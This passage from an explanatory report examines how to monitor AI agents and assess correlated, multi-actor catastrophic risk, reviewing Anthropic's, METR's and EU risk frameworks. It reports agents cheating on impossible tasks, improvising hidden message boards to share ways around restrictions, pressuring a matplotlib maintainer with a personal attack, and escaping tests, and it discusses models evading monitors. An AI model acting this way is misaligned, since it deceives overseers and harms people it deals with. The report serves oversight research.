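| What to watch | The few most capable models, and patterns across all the instances of each | As many agents as possible, the principals behind them, and incidents at every company |
| Who can watch | The developer, and any outside testers it admits | Developers, cloud companies, websites, users and governments, each holding a part |
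| What it costs | Long expert work on each model, and access to confidential records | Common standards, false alarms and some loss of privacy |
| What it misses | Weaker models, downloaded copies, and harm that arises between different companies' agents | A rare ability or hidden aim that a brief check would not reveal |

Outsiders can do some of the close study. In summer 2026, Anthropic ran simulations to look for serious misconduct in models from six developers, five of them its competitors. Patterns across instances are harder to study from outside, because only the company running them has the records. METR's investigators had to work at OpenAI's offices to find out how 1,200 agents had cooperated.

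*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all relied on three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. Closely studying those three families would therefore reveal something about almost every agent surveyed, but less about how each one behaves with its own tools and instructions. Only four of the 30 came with safety tests of the agent itself.

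The same survey found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries, so wide coverage is still far from complete. Most of the agents it covered don't disclose by default that they are AI. An empty entry doesn't prove that a company skipped a test, since the survey relied on public documents and companies' replies. The survey also left out systems that companies use only internally. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased research model, so a list of products would have missed them.

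Much of the expense of monitoring widely comes from checking false alarms. Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 tasks a day, and ten of these are harmful. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest will produce about 1,009 alarms, of which nine are real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the company needs 21 full-time reviewers, who will spend over 99 per cent of their time on harmless tasks.

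### Three hundred checks

Suppose 1 per cent of a model's instances misbehave, independently of one another, and an inspector checks 300 at random. Then

chance of seeing at least one = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95 per cent

If an inspector checks 300 instances and all behave well, the inspector can be fairly confident that the true fault rate is below 1 per cent. The number of checks needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one faulty instance is roughly 3 divided by the fault rate, so a fault in one instance per thousand needs about 3,000 checks.

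Now suppose that the instances all misbehave together on one day in a hundred, when some shared condition such as a faulty update is present. The average rate is still 1 per cent, but the chance of detection now depends on how many separate conditions the checks sample. An inspector who makes all 300 checks on one day has only a 1 per cent chance of seeing anything wrong. If the bad days fall at random, checking ten instances on each of 30 days raises the chance to 26 per cent, and checking one on each of 300 days brings it back to 95 per cent.

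An inspector who starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the fault exists should lower that estimate to about 5 per cent after 300 clean checks, if the checks are independent. If the fault depends on a shared condition and all the checks took place on one day, the estimate should stay at almost 50 per cent.

Extra checks don't help if the condition that triggers the bad behavior never arises during inspection. OpenAI's agents began looking for ways to cheat when they met impossible tasks, and then found others doing the same. An inspector who tested each copy alone on a solvable task might have passed every one. It is therefore better to vary the tasks, instructions, tools and dates, and to run some tests on groups, than to repeat one test. But inspectors can only vary conditions they have thought of, and finding the others takes close study that wide coverage leaves no time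 for.

### When small incidents come first

Independent failures usually give some warning. Suppose one incident in a thousand is catastrophic and the rest are minor. On average, 999 minor incidents will come before the first catastrophe. Even if defenders hear of only a tenth of them, they will get about a hundred warnings, and there is only about a 1 per cent chance that the catastrophe comes before any warning.

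Anthropic calls one such minor incident a "real-world warning sign". After a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library, rejected a change proposed by an autonomous agent, the agent published a personal attack on him to get him to reverse the decision. The incident involved one agent and one victim, and other people could learn from it before anything worse happened.

A coordinated adversary may give no warning, because if it knows that a small offence would expose it, it has reason to commit none until it can succeed. A flaw that depends on a shared condition can also stay hidden until that condition occurs, and then every copy misbehaves at once. A year without incidents is therefore reassuring if failures are independent, but it provides little evidence about either of these dangers. An assessor who cites a lack of incidents as evidence of safety is assuming that failures would be independent.

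Coordination sometimes comes with warning, though. OpenAI researchers had seen models improvise message boards since at least May. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes another case from mid-June, in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki. They were only supposed to read the internet, but they used the wiki to exchange answers and ways around their restrictions. According to Anderson, OpenAI did not notice the board that it erased five days before the attack on Hugging Face.

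Those agents had little reason to avoid detection, unlike an adversary with a long-term plan. For groups like OpenAI's, the difficulty was getting someone to recognise the early signs.

### Who hears about an incident

Outside researchers discovered the posts on the German wiki. OpenAI later acknowledged the incident and, as Clark reports, said it was working on a framework for when and how to share cases of misalignment. A framework would help, but a company that decides what to disclose has a reason to leave out embarrassing cases.

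Disclosure can prompt other companies to look for the same fault, as OpenAI's account of its models' escape prompted Anthropic to do. If OpenAI had disclosed the wiki incident in June, other developers could have searched their records for improvised message boards a month before the attack.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose central hubs for reports of incidents and security flaws. Only vetted people and designated monitoring systems would have access, so that nobody could use the reports to cause harm. A government could run such a hub for companies that would rather not show their records to competitors. The government could also add its own findings, as the UK's AI Security Institute did when it published an account of its test.

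Reports help with counting actors only if they include the base model, the principal, any contractor or system that several companies share, and any contact between the agents. Without these details, the four developers' breaches in Irregular's test environment would look like four independent failures.

### Number plates for agents

Eighteen days after the AI agents first tried to get data from Alibaba's map service, Tencent confirmed that the agents came from one of its evaluations. If each agent had carried a reliable label, Alibaba would have known whom to contact on the first day.

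Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare such labels to the number plates that link cars to drivers. They propose three tools that work together. Identity binding links an agent or its actions to an accountable person or company. Certification confirms facts about an instance, such as which tools it can use and how much it may do without approval. An agent ID identifies the instance and holds this information in one place. The owner's name need not be public, since a trusted registry could keep it for legal cases or confirm only that a real person is responsible.

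*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that makes recommendations to its user across many websites, then malfunctions and starts flooding discussion forums with junk. Each site can withdraw the agent's access or block its address, but the agent can move on to new sites. The sites could tell the user, but the user may be running many agents and paying little attention to any of them. If the agent had the same ID on every site, a complaint from one site could warn all the others.

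However, IDs are useful only if other people recognise them. According to *Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта* (2026), an article in the Russian technology press, Tomašev and colleagues concede that people can copy or forge IDs and that watching every interaction may cost too much. Criminals also don't want to register. Websites could refuse to deal with agents without IDs, but until most do, IDs will mainly help to find honest owners whose agents have gone wrong.

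Even a perfect registry would count principals rather than actors. Ten registered owners may belong to one gang, and one owner's agents may work against each other. The registry would give investigators the owners' names, but investigators would still have to find out whether the owners communicate and share a plan.

### What a check on one agent can miss

Suppose a hotel runs sixty booking agents, and each accepts one more guest than its share of rooms allows because somebody usually cancels. A reviewer who reads one agent's records will see a sensible precaution, but if nobody cancels, sixty guests will have no room. The reviewer can find this problem only by adding up the bookings from all the agents.

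A person can also deliberately divide a harmful task among agents, as GTG-1002 did. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that groups of agents were more vulnerable to misuse than a single agent in most of the arrangements tested, and that no one arrangement was always safer. Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents that accept correction individually may not accept it as a group.

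Agents may stop behaving well if doing so puts them at a disadvantage. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Harry Law (2026) imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, ten carry on and return with a full catch, and fewer captains may heed the next warning. An inspector who interviewed the ninety captains would learn nothing about this pressure on them. Bariach and Law want developers to put as much effort into the conditions under which agents meet as into the agents themselves.

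Monitors therefore need to check the group's combined records, including totals, shared files, messages and who gave work to whom. This is feasible when one company runs all the agents. If the agents belong to sixty different hotels, nobody has all the records, and a defender needs the IDs and shared reports of the wider plan. Developers still test groups of agents very little. In August 2026, Anderson knew of only two examples in their published safety reports: Vending-Bench Arena and some basic tests of Claude Opus 5.

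### A monitor with the same faults

No person can read everything that thousands of agents write, so companies use AI to monitor AI. A monitor built on the same model as the agents may share their blind spots. It also reads what they read, so a document that misleads the agents may also mislead it. Anderson recommends that the monitor always be a different model, ideally one from a different family. He says monitors are usually a different model already, but not usually from a different family.

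A company whose agents run on Claude could use GPT or Gemini as the monitor, but it would have to share its records with another developer's system. The protection would also be partial, because different developers' models still make some of the same errors. Some faults may be common to all of them, such as the leniency that Kahn describes towards agents facing shutdown. Withholding from the monitor what will happen to the agent it reviews may help more with that fault.

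### The safeguards in "Distributional AGI Safety"

Tomašev and colleagues propose a market for AI agents with safety rules built in. They arrange the safeguards in four layers: market design, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring while the market runs, and outside regulation. They expect every safeguard to fail sometimes, so they rely on the others to catch what it misses. They acknowledge that this works only if the safeguards mostly fail for different reasons.

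The market's design is the most original layer. Every agent would have an unforgeable ID tied to a legal owner, and so would any agents it created. A permanent log would let investigators trace a harmful result back to the decision that started it. If activity suddenly surged, automatic circuit breakers would slow particular agents or, in the worst case, pause everything inessential until someone found the cause. An agent might have to deposit money before taking on a risky task, and would lose it if an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence.

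Some of the rules concern prices. A tiny charge for each interaction could discourage agents from flooding a system with requests, as Anthropic's agents did. Another charge would apply to agents that fill a shared database with repetitive material, which makes it slower and less accurate for everyone else. An agent that runs careful checks is slower and more expensive than one that doesn't. Tomašev and colleagues hope that customers will pay extra for certified agents, but they admit that it is hard to estimate the risks of complex tasks in advance.

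In the monitoring layer, overseers would look for abilities that groups of agents have but no single agent does. They would track the hardest tasks that groups can complete and look for clusters of agents that keep working together. This could reveal many specialised agents turning into one capable actor, which tests of each agent would miss.

| Safeguard | Where people have tried it |
|---|---|
| Training and adversarial tests for single models | Developers do both routinely |
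| Closed test environments | In common use, though several leaked in 2026 |
| Common standards for connecting agents | In use, but mainly to make agents more useful |
| Checks on who owns an account | Banks and many online services make them; nothing comparable exists for dealings between agents |
| Circuit breakers | Stock exchanges halt trading; for agents, work has only begun |
| Liability for a group's actions | Company law provides it for firms; its extension to groups of agents is a proposal |
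| A market-wide registry, deposits and limits on groups' abilities | Proposals |

Tomašev and colleagues say that many of their measures still need development. The measures' record in other fields is encouraging but doesn't prove that they will work for AI agents. For example, a stock exchange can halt trading because it runs the market, but nobody runs the internet, where most agents now interact.

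The plan also requires somebody to run the registry and the circuit breakers, and a powerful company or a group of agents might gain control of them. A single actor could then switch off the protections that defenders had built against many independent sources of risk. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this danger but don't have a complete answer.

Chan and colleagues consider oversight layers, which let a person intervene in what an agent does, and rollbacks, which undo its actions, most useful against misuse and misalignment. Both are useful even if only one company adopts them. Common languages and ways of enforcing promises between agents matter more for preventing failures of cooperation, and they need wide adoption. IDs help with both kinds of problem. An assessor who can't decide between the two threat models could therefore start with oversight and rollbacks while working towards common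 IDs. Rollbacks can't undo every harm, however. A hotel can reverse a refund, but not the disclosure of a guest's address to a thief.

### Isolated agents or open channels

Agents that can't reach one another can't coordinate or copy one another's bad behavior. Tomašev and colleagues agree that complete isolation from the outside world would give strong protection, but they prefer a partly open environment because agents are valuable only if they can affect the real world. Developers would define, monitor and control every route in and out, since harm could escape through any of them. Tomašev and colleagues would also have people approve important actions, but they warn that the number of requests could overwhelm the reviewers.

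OpenAI's experience partly supports open channels. If its agents had used an official message board instead of an improvised one, their posts might have alerted the company within hours. But the incident is a poor test of isolation with proper monitoring, because OpenAI had deliberately switched off monitoring systems for those evaluations, as Anderson points out.

An official channel can also spread misconduct. The shared library did this among Google DeepMind's copies of Gemini, and nobody read the copies' complaints in time. An official channel is therefore safer than secrecy only if someone reads it and can act quickly on what they find. Providing one doesn't stop agents from setting up a private channel, but it does make a private channel easier to recognise as suspicious.

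Whether to isolate agents or let them communicate depends partly on the work. Agents that check one another's refunds should be kept apart, because the check relies on independent judgments. So should agents that take a test individually. An open channel is better for agents that must share a task, such as converting one codebase, because isolated agents would accidentally obstruct one another. Neither arrangement protects against a flaw the agents already share.

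### Observations that should change the plan

An observation should change an assessor's mind only if it is much more likely under one assumption than the other. These would be reasons to shift money towards close study of a few systems:

- Copies of a model that work for different owners, on unrelated tasks, take steps towards the same end, and nothing in their instructions explains it.
- Agents give up something they value to help other agents, even when they could still have succeeded alone.
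- Minor incidents with a model suddenly stop although its use is growing and nobody has fixed anything.

These would be reasons to shift it towards wide coverage:

- Investigators trace incidents to different principals and find no contact, common model, shared supplier or recent update that connects them.
- Defenders stop one group or withdraw one model, and incidents continue at nearly the same rate.
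- Copies of a model regularly report or obstruct one another's misconduct.
- An open-weight model gains the particular ability that the threat model depends on.

If a single repair ends incidents at several companies, the assessor should suspect a common cause and look for other users of whatever was faulty.

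## Checking a published risk assessment

Developers, outside testers and regulators now publish long documents about catastrophic AI risk. Few readers could repeat the tests behind them, but anyone can check what the assessors counted and what they took for granted. Chin observes that people commonly look at AI risk from the perspective of one independent tool or agent, so an assessment may rest on a single-actor assumption that nobody deliberately chose. Five questions help to find it:

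1. What do the assessors count as one actor? It might be a model, a running copy, a company or a criminal gang.
2. Do they treat failures as independent, and why? The place to look is wherever they multiply probabilities or rely on several safeguards at once.
3. Do they consider groups of instances as well as single ones?
4. Do they add up risk across developers?
5. What evidence would change their assumption? An answer written before the evidence arrives is worth more than one written afterwards.

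### Anthropic's unit is a computation

Anthropic's latest Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, covers the period to 15 July. The blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists the report's three threat models: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment part of the report covers Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally.

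In that part, Anthropic defines misalignment as a hidden property of "a specific computation" that a model carries out in a particular situation, so the unit is smaller than a model or even an instance. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi likes this definition apart from some details. Under it, the same instance can produce a misaligned computation at one time and not at another. The total risk is the expected catastrophic harm from all such computations, minus the harm Anthropic prevents.

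Expected harms can be added into a total whether or not the failures are independent. But the total is an average, so it doesn't show whether the harm would come from scattered computations or from ten thousand at once.

The definition leaves out honest mistakes. thezvi relays an objection from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares that an AI could carelessly start many subagents that then go wrong, even though the first AI was never misaligned. Someone counting only misaligned computations would start with the subagents and miss the carelessness that produced them.

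Anthropic separately assesses the risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned. It considers this risk low because that person would have to evade its monitoring and would probably have no motive to cause a catastrophe. The argument about motive is weakest for someone planning a coup with a secretly loyal model, who has an obvious motive and may also control the monitoring. thezvi adds that someone might plant a flaw for a modest purpose and cause much more harm than they intended.

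### Where independence comes in

Anthropic breaks the risk from each type of misalignment into three factors:

risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm not prevented

Suppose the chance is 2 per cent, the harm is 1,000 units and Anthropic's safeguards usually let through a tenth of the harm. The risk is then 2 units. But if misalignment that escapes testing is also good at escaping the safeguards, they might let through eight-tenths, which makes the risk 16 units. The formula is correct as long as the last factor describes the misalignment that escapes testing. thezvi makes this objection to Anthropic's claim that it would be somewhat likely to prevent harm from unknown, widespread misalignment. If nobody has detected the misalignment, it is hard to see how anyone would have stopped the harm.

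Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to be good at secretly undermining oversight, and it concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Its eight reassuring claims therefore provide fewer than eight separate reasons for reassurance.

A second argument also depends on independence, though less openly. Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would try to do harm several times, that many of the attempts would happen where Anthropic is watching, and that noticing one would probably be enough to stop the rest. Suppose Anthropic has a 15 per cent chance of noticing each attempt. If 20 attempts are independent, its chance of noticing at least one is 96 per cent. If whatever hides one attempt hides them all, the chance stays at 15 per cent. thezvi points out that Anthropic did not notice its own models' break-ins during tests until OpenAI's disclosure prompted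 a review.

### Misalignment that depends on context

Anthropic distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which occurs across many kinds of input and so should show up in training or testing, from context-dependent misalignment, which requires conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. It considers unknown, severe pervasive misalignment very unlikely. For context-dependent misalignment, it claims only that the expected harm is low, and "with less confidence". It reasons partly that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models aren't capable enough. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes this as more of a heuristic than an argument. thezvi finds the support weak but thinks the conclusion is probably true for now.

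He also doubts that misalignment is less dangerous when it appears only under narrow conditions. A model might misbehave only when it is confident nobody is testing it, or when it has a great deal to gain. In either case, it would behave well until its behavior mattered.

A condition that is rare among inputs can also reach many instances at once, as the impossible tasks did at OpenAI. Anderson describes this danger, in which a whole group turns bad without any lasting aim. Anthropic has given some thought to how misconduct spreads. An earlier risk document has a section on limits to "the propagation of complex plans and of context-dependent misalignment". In the August report, two of the eight routes to catastrophe involve a model helping later misaligned models through hidden flaws in code or through their training data, which would be coordination between generations of models. But a single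 rating of "low" can't show how much of the risk comes from large groups.

### What changed Anthropic's rating

The August report raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". According to thezvi, Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents, so evidence can apparently change its view. But he complains that the ratings have no strict definitions and that Anthropic promises to invest in some safeguards "if required" without saying when they would be required.

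The part on automated research is more specific. In one test, a model must find the causes of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85 per cent would indicate a model that could replace its researchers, and Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent. Readers can disagree with this threshold, but they will know when a model has passed it. For misalignment, a comparable commitment might be to raise the rating if copies of a model working for different teams were found pursuing the same unauthorised goal.

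Anthropic also revised an old rating, and now says that a risk it called "very low" in February was "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons were off in those chats for eleven months. This counts as one failure with 133 million chances to do harm. An assessor who had multiplied a small failure rate by the number of chats would not have expected the filters to be off in all of them.

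Outside reviewers can catch a weak argument sooner. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February edition, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" rating, though that doesn't show the rating was wrong. The trust that helps govern Anthropic could have requested an outside review of the August edition, but thezvi notes that it had not.

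### Four companies, and one model at a time

METR's own Frontier Risk Report, from May 2026, instead treats the actor as a group from the outset. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. The report's main finding, as summarised in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", which METR defines as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge".

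METR looked inside four companies, so it could compare them in a way no single developer can. Estimating their combined risk would still require working out whether a rogue deployment at one company would make one at another more likely. The same training methods might produce the same motive in each company's models, or a shared contractor might leave the same security gap at each company.

The European Union's code of practice considers risk one model at a time. Chin quotes its definition of risk modelling as specifying "pathways through which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise". He lists its four main risks as cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. This approach makes sense for a regulator, who needs to know which company must do what. It works less well for harm that arises from interactions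 between two companies' models, since each company could trace the pathways from its own model and find nothing alarming.

| Question | Anthropic's Risk Report, August 2026 | METR's Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is one actor? | A "specific computation"; people who tamper with models come under a separate heading | "A set of agents" inside a company | A model |
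| Are failures independent? | Mixed: Anthropic says many claims depend on one, but its argument about repeated attempts needs separate chances of detection | Not stated in the main finding | Not stated in the definition, though "compounding or cascading" is one trait used to select risks |
| Are groups of instances included? | Partly, through repeated attempts and help for later models | Yes | Not stated in the definition or the four main risks |
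| Is risk added across developers? | No; the misalignment total covers two of Anthropic's models | Not stated in the main finding, which draws on four companies | Not stated in the definition |
| What would change the assumption? | Incidents raised the misalignment rating afterwards; automated research has a test score set in advance | Not stated in the main finding | Not stated in the definition |

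### Six acceptable risks

Suppose six developers each have a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, which each considers acceptable, and suppose the public would accept 1 per cent a year from the whole industry. If the risks are independent, the total is about 3 per cent, three times what the public would accept, even though every developer is within its own limit. A regulator could limit each developer to a sixth of the 1 per cent, but it would have to lower everyone's limit when a seventh developer entered the industry.

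Developers also estimate marginal risk, which is the risk each one adds given that the others exist. Anthropic's August report covers both its absolute and its marginal risk. Marginal risk can mislead when several developers share a weakness. Suppose an attacker needs only one poorly protected model and doesn't care whose it is. If all six developers' models are poorly protected, improving any one of them would change nothing, because the attacker would use one of the other five. Each developer's marginal risk is then zero, even though the total risk is 3 per cent.

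In the table's first case, a strong safeguard cuts a developer's own risk from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent. In the second, the total risk falls to 0.6 per cent only when all six developers have the safeguard.

| Source of the risk | No developer adds the safeguard | One does | All six do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer's own AI may go wrong | 3.0% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| An attacker uses whichever model is least protected | 3.0% | 3.0% | 0.6% |

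The second row supports the developers' usual reply that restraint by one company may not lower the total risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that such restraint could raise it. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Suppose a careful company with a yearly risk of 0.2 per cent closes, and its customers move to a careless one, whose yearly risk rises from 1 per cent to 1.3 per cent. The total then rises from about 1.2 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

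The reply is much weaker for the first row, where a developer's own AI might escape or sabotage its research. A careful developer removes some of that danger whatever its competitors do, unless they become more careless as a result. So when a developer says that restraint would be pointless, it matters which kind of risk it means. Every developer also has a commercial interest in believing this reply, and all of them can make it at once. Anthropic says the situation it describes "has not yet arisen".

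Events in August 2026 show why developers watch one another. OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, while Anthropic's staff were using Model 2 heavily. One commentator argued in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that if everyone else slowed down and Anthropic didn't pause internally, Anthropic would most likely reach AGI first.

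### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy separates what the company plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first list includes keeping or improving its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. The second list is more demanding, and Anthropic says of its recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It has instead committed to staying in line with them when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

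If two developers each promise to act only once they are sure the other will too, both may wait indefinitely, even though both would prefer to act. An outside body with access to both could break the deadlock by telling each what the other is doing. Anthropic says the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. In June, Anthropic (2026) also proposed that governments require frontier developers to test for catastrophic risks, bring in outside evaluators and disclose incidents.

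Another clause reduces the number of adversaries. At the highest threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer protect its models against the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime covering the industry. Developers inside the regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their models' weights, which would save money if the regime works but leave a gap in their defenses if a member cheats.

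Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to bring its own risk down to an acceptable level regardless of competitors. An Anthropic employee, writing personally in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the company always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers had nothing similar. The critic thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. Both can be right, since people may rely on a promise without reading its exceptions. New public goals for safety work partly replace the old commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic does not regard them as hard commitments, although it says that missing them would "reflect poorly" on the company.

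The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable ones. Anthropic, by contrast, promises to do more if others do more. Before reducing its safeguards, OpenAI must confirm that such a release has happened and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

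The last condition prevents two developers from repeatedly undercutting each other, but every developer could still lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful company. The harm from this depends on the type of risk. OpenAI's lower safeguards might add little risk when attackers can use the least protected model instead. But when the danger is that OpenAI's own AI goes wrong, lower safeguards add risk directly, and the condition about overall risk should rule them out. Readers of any future announcement under this clause should check which case OpenAI is claiming.

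### How 272 experts rank the risks

Companies' documents reflect the risks they have chosen to study, so comparing them with a wider group's priorities is useful. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method. In each of three rounds, the experts gave anonymous ratings and reasons, saw what the others had written, and could change their answers. They rated 24 risks for the five years to late 2030. More than a million deaths, for example, or more than $100 billion in losses counted as a catastrophe.

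Competition between developers or states tied for first place in severity, with an average of 3.49 out of 5. The experts estimated a 16.6 per cent chance that it would lead to catastrophe without new precautions, and about 7 per cent if companies and governments took pragmatic ones. Multi-agent risks, which come from AI systems interacting with one another, have their own category. They are not among the five most severe risks or the five that experts most often named as a top concern. With pragmatic precautions, their estimated chance of catastrophe is between 5 and 10 per cent, while five other risks remain above 10.

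The experts therefore took one kind of multi-actor risk very seriously and ranked another lower. But only 0.05 points separate first and fifth place in severity, so a modest difference in rank may mean little. The survey also ended months before 1,200 of OpenAI's agents organised themselves on a message board. Experts rated severity only for risks in their own field, and Saeri and colleagues say the percentages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. Some categories also overlap. For example, an AI-designed biological weapon could belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, and either category could involve one attacker or many.

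The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review of the evidence, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. None of these headings is specifically for harm from interactions between AI systems. Collusion between pricing agents, for instance, could count as a malfunction or a systemic risk, so a reader may have to look under both headings.

The second question also applies to the Delphi study. Its experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 10 per cent or more for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming no new precautions. If each of the 18 stood at exactly 10 per cent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent if they were independent and 10 per cent if they could only happen together. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for this combined probability, and they warn that catastrophic outcomes are "likely correlated", so readers should not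 infer a high one.
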